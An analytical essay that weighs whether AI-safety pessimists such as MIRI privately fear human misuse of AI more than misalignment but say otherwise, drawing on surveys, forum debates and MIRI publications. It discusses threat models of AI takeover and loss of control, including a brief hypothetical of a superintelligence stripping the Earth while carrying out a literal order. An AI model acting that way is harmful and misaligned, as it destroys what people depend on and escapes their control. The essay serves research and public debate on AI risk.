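When people have a strategic motive to stay quiet about misuse, their silence is a poor guide to what they believe. Even with that motive, nearly four in five quiet speakers do rank misuse lower, so a pessimist's silence doesn't show that they are hiding something. Nobody has measured how often pessimists hold back for this reason, so the evidence has to come from what they have written and when they wrote it.

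### Whether the ranking is older than the motive

If Aschenbrenner's essays and Washington's interest in an AI race had caused pessimists to play down misuse, they should have ranked it higher before 2024. But Yudkowsky already ranked terrorists below well-meaning researchers as a risk in 2004. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he calls alignment lethally difficult because he thinks even goals much more modest than perfect or provable alignment are out of reach. If the most careful researchers can't achieve those goals, terrorists can't either.

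However, the motive also predates 2024. simeon_c explained in 2023 how fear of misuse leads to racing, and Karnofsky had worried about the "competition" frame in 2021. Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, writes that being "ultra cautious around messaging that could shorten AI timelines" has been one of its top obsessions for more than two decades. He calls this one of the most annoying constraints on everything he has written there. So MIRI never ranked the risks without considering how its words might speed up AI. The 2024 essays came too late to have caused the ranking, but the dates don't rule out an older strategic motive.

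Outside MIRI, researchers did not rank misuse especially low. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports answers that 75 AI safety and governance researchers gave in August 2020. The researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and estimated how likely various causes were. The median answers for deliberate misuse, for war and for each of three misalignment scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%. Misalignment ranked first overall, since the median respondent gave its three scenarios 50% in total. The respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more.

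If fear of a race had led people to rank misuse lower, the effect should have grown after 2024, when officials began to talk about a Manhattan Project for AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* provides evidence against this. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk said where the field should put more or less effort, and 43 of them wanted more effort on stopping people from using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On balance, respondents slightly favored less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

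One commenter thought this result partly reflected who had been invited and what the organisers had told them to read, which included prominent memos urging more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter noted that MIRI's circle is separate from the group that dominated the event. Wanting more effort on a problem also isn't the same as ranking it higher, since respondents may have thought it neglected. Still, this part of the field was paying more attention to power concentration when it had more reason than ever to keep quiet about it.

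### Whether pessimism is reason enough

Pessimists' probability estimates may be enough to explain why they rank extinction above misuse, without any strategic motive. In *The Problem*, MIRI writes that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. That leaves less than 10% for all other outcomes, so even if a tyrant got hold of every superintelligence that humans managed to control, extinction would be more than nine times as likely as tyranny. On those numbers, someone would rank misuse first only if they considered tyranny more than nine times as bad as extinction, as some people might, perhaps including Ruthenis.

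Two people can agree on how likely humans are to misuse a superintelligence they control and still rank misuse and misalignment in opposite orders. Suppose both think there is a 40% chance of catastrophic misuse if superintelligence stays under human control. A pessimist who gives control a 5% chance gets a 2% risk of catastrophic misuse and a 95% risk from misalignment. An optimist who gives control a 90% chance gets a 36% risk from misuse and a 10% risk from misalignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes looking for safety methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over the AI. The optimist has a strong reason to want such methods, while the pessimist would welcome any method that prevents a takeover.

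Pessimists doubt that a superintelligence that obeys one person would be much easier to build than one that loves humanity. A forum dialogue about concentrated power explains why. In its example, Elon Musk tells a superintelligence to terraform Mars, and it strips the Earth for materials because nothing in the order forbade it. To do what Musk meant, it would have to know whether he would mind losing California's redwoods to solar panels. It would also have to decide whether to follow an order he gives drunk and will regret in the morning. Serving one man well therefore looks almost as hard as serving everybody, and a would-be dictator would probably die along with everyone else. The author does think concentrated power would be a serious danger in a world that had solved this problem.

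A reader of the dialogue objected that a dictator doesn't need superintelligence. Mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated secret police could keep a regime in power indefinitely, and they require much weaker AI than killing everyone would. In another discussion, someone similarly argued that people have to deal with catastrophic misuse first because it becomes possible first. MIRI's 90% concerns how the dangers of superintelligence rank against each other, so someone could accept it and still think that a dictatorship is the more urgent threat of the next few years.

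The pessimists' theory is enough to explain why they rank misalignment as the top risk once superintelligence exists. It doesn't explain why they say so little about weaker AI, but that may not be strategic either. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may leave terrorism to the many officials already working on it.

The theory could itself be a motivated belief. In a discussion about how honest to be with politicians, one participant described the idea that humanity should unite against a shared adversary and stop racing as a lovely story. The participant thought the story was convenient for people who want a treaty, and suspected that some of them had stopped asking whether it was true.

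MIRI's history makes this less likely. It spent its early years on technical alignment research, and Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal assumed that somebody could give a superintelligence the right goals. MIRI later concluded that nobody was close to doing so, which was inconvenient for a research institute because it meant admitting that its own research had not succeeded. From 2023 it shifted towards policy and public communication. But the belief became more useful once MIRI was campaigning for a ban, so its origin doesn't show that MIRI would drop it now if the evidence changed.

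### What MIRI tells the public and specialists

*The Problem*, which MIRI wrote for general readers, has no section on misuse. It says that superintelligence would kill everyone whether a company or a military built it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. MIRI writes that building an artificial superintelligence (ASI) doesn't mean you have it, because "the ASI has you", and that getting the "right" people to build it before the "wrong" people do would not help.

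MIRI also doesn't mention terrorists where it easily could have. It wants governments to create an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects, and hopes this will appeal to people who don't yet support a full ban. A bioweapon plot would probably have persuaded more officials, but MIRI's examples of smaller emergencies are a flood of misinformation from bots during a health crisis and AIs that slow down the internet by getting stuck in loops.

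In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI count misuse, war and lock-in as catastrophic risks alongside loss of control. They point out that an off switch would also help against terrorism, which gives officials who doubt the alignment problem a reason to want one.

*The Problem* and Barnett and Scher's paper differ in emphasis but rank the risks the same way. A reader who saw only *The Problem* could easily conclude that MIRI isn't worried about misuse. Barnett and Scher call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and say it would probably end in extinction. Their other three risks lead to "catastrophic harm", which people might survive.

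One reader complained that the agenda lumps together disasters humanity could recover from and disasters it couldn't. The person defending the agenda conceded this, and suggested that people who care most about the long-term future should treat loss of control as the worst risk, followed perhaps by lock-in, and then by misuse and war. This ranking, given in response to a direct question, matched the public one, as one would hope if the defender had only been selective about what to say.

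The choice of audience is also hard to reconcile with strategic silence. Barnett and Scher addressed the agenda partly to the US national security community, the people most likely to respond to talk of enemies by starting a government AGI project. If MIRI had feared a race above all, it would have avoided discussing misuse with them first, and written about it more freely for ordinary readers, who can't start a race. Barnett and Scher even concede in their scenario table that a US national project would keep misuse low, which supporters of such a project could quote. *The Problem* more likely leaves misuse out because it is a short introduction to a different danger.

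### Who has admitted holding back

Few writers admit to strategic silence about AI risks. The clearest admission comes from Ruthenis, who ended *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022) with "I think we should all shut up about certain matters." He ranked misuse high. He thought that if researchers prevented AI from killing everyone, the next danger was an eternal dystopia, with a probability above 90%. He therefore had both the belief that misuse was a major danger and a motive not to discuss it well before Aschenbrenner wrote. But he stated both publicly, and misuse was only part of what he wanted to keep quiet.

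*ASI will likely be misaligned* includes a fictional speaker, Alice, who takes misuse seriously but won't discuss it. Her character shows that the author understood the motive for staying silent, but it doesn't show how many real people act on it.

The participant who called the case for uniting against AI a lovely story also described something closer to motivated belief. This person thought AI safety advocates talk about controlling or pausing AI because anyone can understand those subjects, and avoid asking whose values a superintelligence should serve. To justify this, the participant said, advocates had distorted some of their own beliefs about how much the question of values matters. The participant suspected that people at MIRI disagreed only because they had spent so long among others who avoided the subject. This is one person's impression, and that person thinks alignment is fairly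 tractable, so would expect the question of values to matter more.

Fear of a race can also make pessimists play down misalignment. In 2021 Bensinger listed reasons why people with high estimates of the danger might not publish them, including the worry that an AI panic could encourage racing. He also thought that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. If both motives are at work, pessimists may understate both misuse and misalignment, and nobody can say in advance how that would affect their ranking of the two.

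Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger seem never to have said that they consider misuse the greater danger but tell the public that misalignment is. This doesn't settle the matter, because a successful liar wouldn't say so. But people in this field discuss their strategy at length on public forums, as Ruthenis did, so a widespread agreement to misstate the ranking would probably have produced more confessions, or at least some leaked messages.

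### MIRI's rule and the opposite charge

MIRI has a stated rule on strategic speech. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI together, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, along with online answers to common questions. In one answer, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects the advice to hide one's fear of superintelligence and talk instead about job losses, data centres' water use or terrorists with chatbots.

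Soares calls this dishonest and thinks listeners notice, because arguments about a problem the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong. Listeners then decide that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. He also thinks it is unnecessary. At dinners where people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists, he heard an elected official reply that he was more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out, perhaps within three years. Soares adds that measures against bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this unfamiliar one.

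The rule forbids a false ranking, so a pessimist who privately feared misuse most would break it by leading with misalignment. But it allows people to say little about misuse, and those who think bioterrorism is secondary have an honest reason to do so, because dwelling on it would give the wrong impression. Soares does say that bioterrorism and job losses are real problems, and that pointing out how they overlap with superintelligence can win support. MIRI has also long been cautious about saying things that might speed up AI, so being candid about the main conclusion has never required it to disclose everything.

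When Soares states the rule, he also accuses others of the opposite distortion, talking up misuse because it persuades people. He says he has spent years watching friends in policy, whom he doesn't name, "shop around problems like ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorists" without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. MIRI has also said that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but offer a watered-down version of that view in public.

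Some evidence supports the charge:

- Dario Amodei told lawmakers that long-term risks are hard to make policy about and that "it may be best to approach them indirectly by addressing more imminent risks". Bensinger quotes this as an example of soft-pedalling.
- One respondent to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* wanted more work on human takeovers partly because they might be easier for politicians and the public to understand.
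- A forum writer offered a pitch about job losses as a way to avoid an argument over alignment.
- Someone who worked with European institutions described about ten civil-society groups that privately believed in existential risk, yet signed a document naming no risk at all.

These people say more about their strategy than the pessimists do about theirs, but none of them quite admits to overstating misuse. Amodei explained his reasoning to the lawmakers, so he was hardly concealing it, and he may think that rules against misuse are good practice for harder problems. Bensinger's stronger complaint is that Amodei called the risks abstract and distant while expecting powerful AI within a few years.

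People may also emphasise misuse because they sincerely worry about it. Eight of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025) hold that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so any danger to civilisation must come from the humans who use it. Others think misuse adds to the danger from autonomous AI. Both groups may warn about terrorists, so a listener can't tell which view a speaker holds without also asking about misalignment.

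Even people in the same small field can misread each other's stated risk rankings. Bensinger read a short review of the book and concluded that its author wasn't very worried about AI takeover. Another researcher pointed out that the reviewer had called the risk of misaligned takeover "enormously important" and only thought it less likely than MIRI does. Bensinger thanked him for the correction. If a colleague can misread a ranking that is stated on the page, accusations based on what people leave out deserve some suspicion.

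In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 people rank misuse high. With no strategic motive, 270 of them talk about it, as do 35 of the other 700, so about 89% of those who talk about misuse rank it high. If the topic's persuasiveness raised that 35 to 280, the share would drop to 49%. Listeners could then infer very little about what a speaker fears most from a warning about misuse.

### What other people rank first

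National security staff, AI experts and AI researchers in general mostly rank misuse higher than MIRI does. They also tend to be less sure that AI will escape control, so we should expect their rankings to differ from MIRI's even if everyone is sincere.

The most recent figures come from a survey of national security professionals that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran between April and July 2026. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI to American security. These respondents deal with adversaries in their work, and the question concerned American security rather than humanity's survival.

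For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 18% for power centralisation and about 17% for misalignment. The plausible range for weapons and cyberattacks was 15% to 27.5%, which includes the estimates for the other two risks, so the order of the three means little.

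A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so a cyberattack that caused that much damage would count the same as human extinction. Yudkowsky could accept all of these numbers and still rank misalignment far ahead, because he cares about how far the harm goes beyond a million deaths. The experts favoured misuse a little more clearly when they chose their own top three concerns. The two most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by about 27%, and power centralisation, chosen by 24%.

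For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked them to name in their own words the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at only 10.6%. Another 9.9% named misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use. Alignment and control got 4.0%, power concentration 3.9% and existential risk 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers. But someone who names deepfakes as their greatest worry may also be quite worried about extinction. The survey also had a response rate of only 7.6%.

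The numbers are much higher when researchers can express more than one worry. According to DailyAI, over 70% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey were significantly worried about dangers such as engineered weapons and authoritarian control.

None of these surveys shows what alignment pessimists say when nobody can identify them. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term AI questions, comes closest. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intend. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave an average of 80%, compared with about 28% among those who named other employers.

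The survey didn't ask about misuse separately, but an 80% chance of catastrophe from misalignment leaves at most 20% for everything else. MIRI's staff therefore seem to have held the same ranking on an unsigned form as their leaders state in public. The survey offered little anonymity, since only five people answered and a colleague ran it, and even sincere answers could reflect motivated belief. Still, the answers are some evidence that the public ranking is sincere, because staff who privately disagreed with it could have said so on the form.
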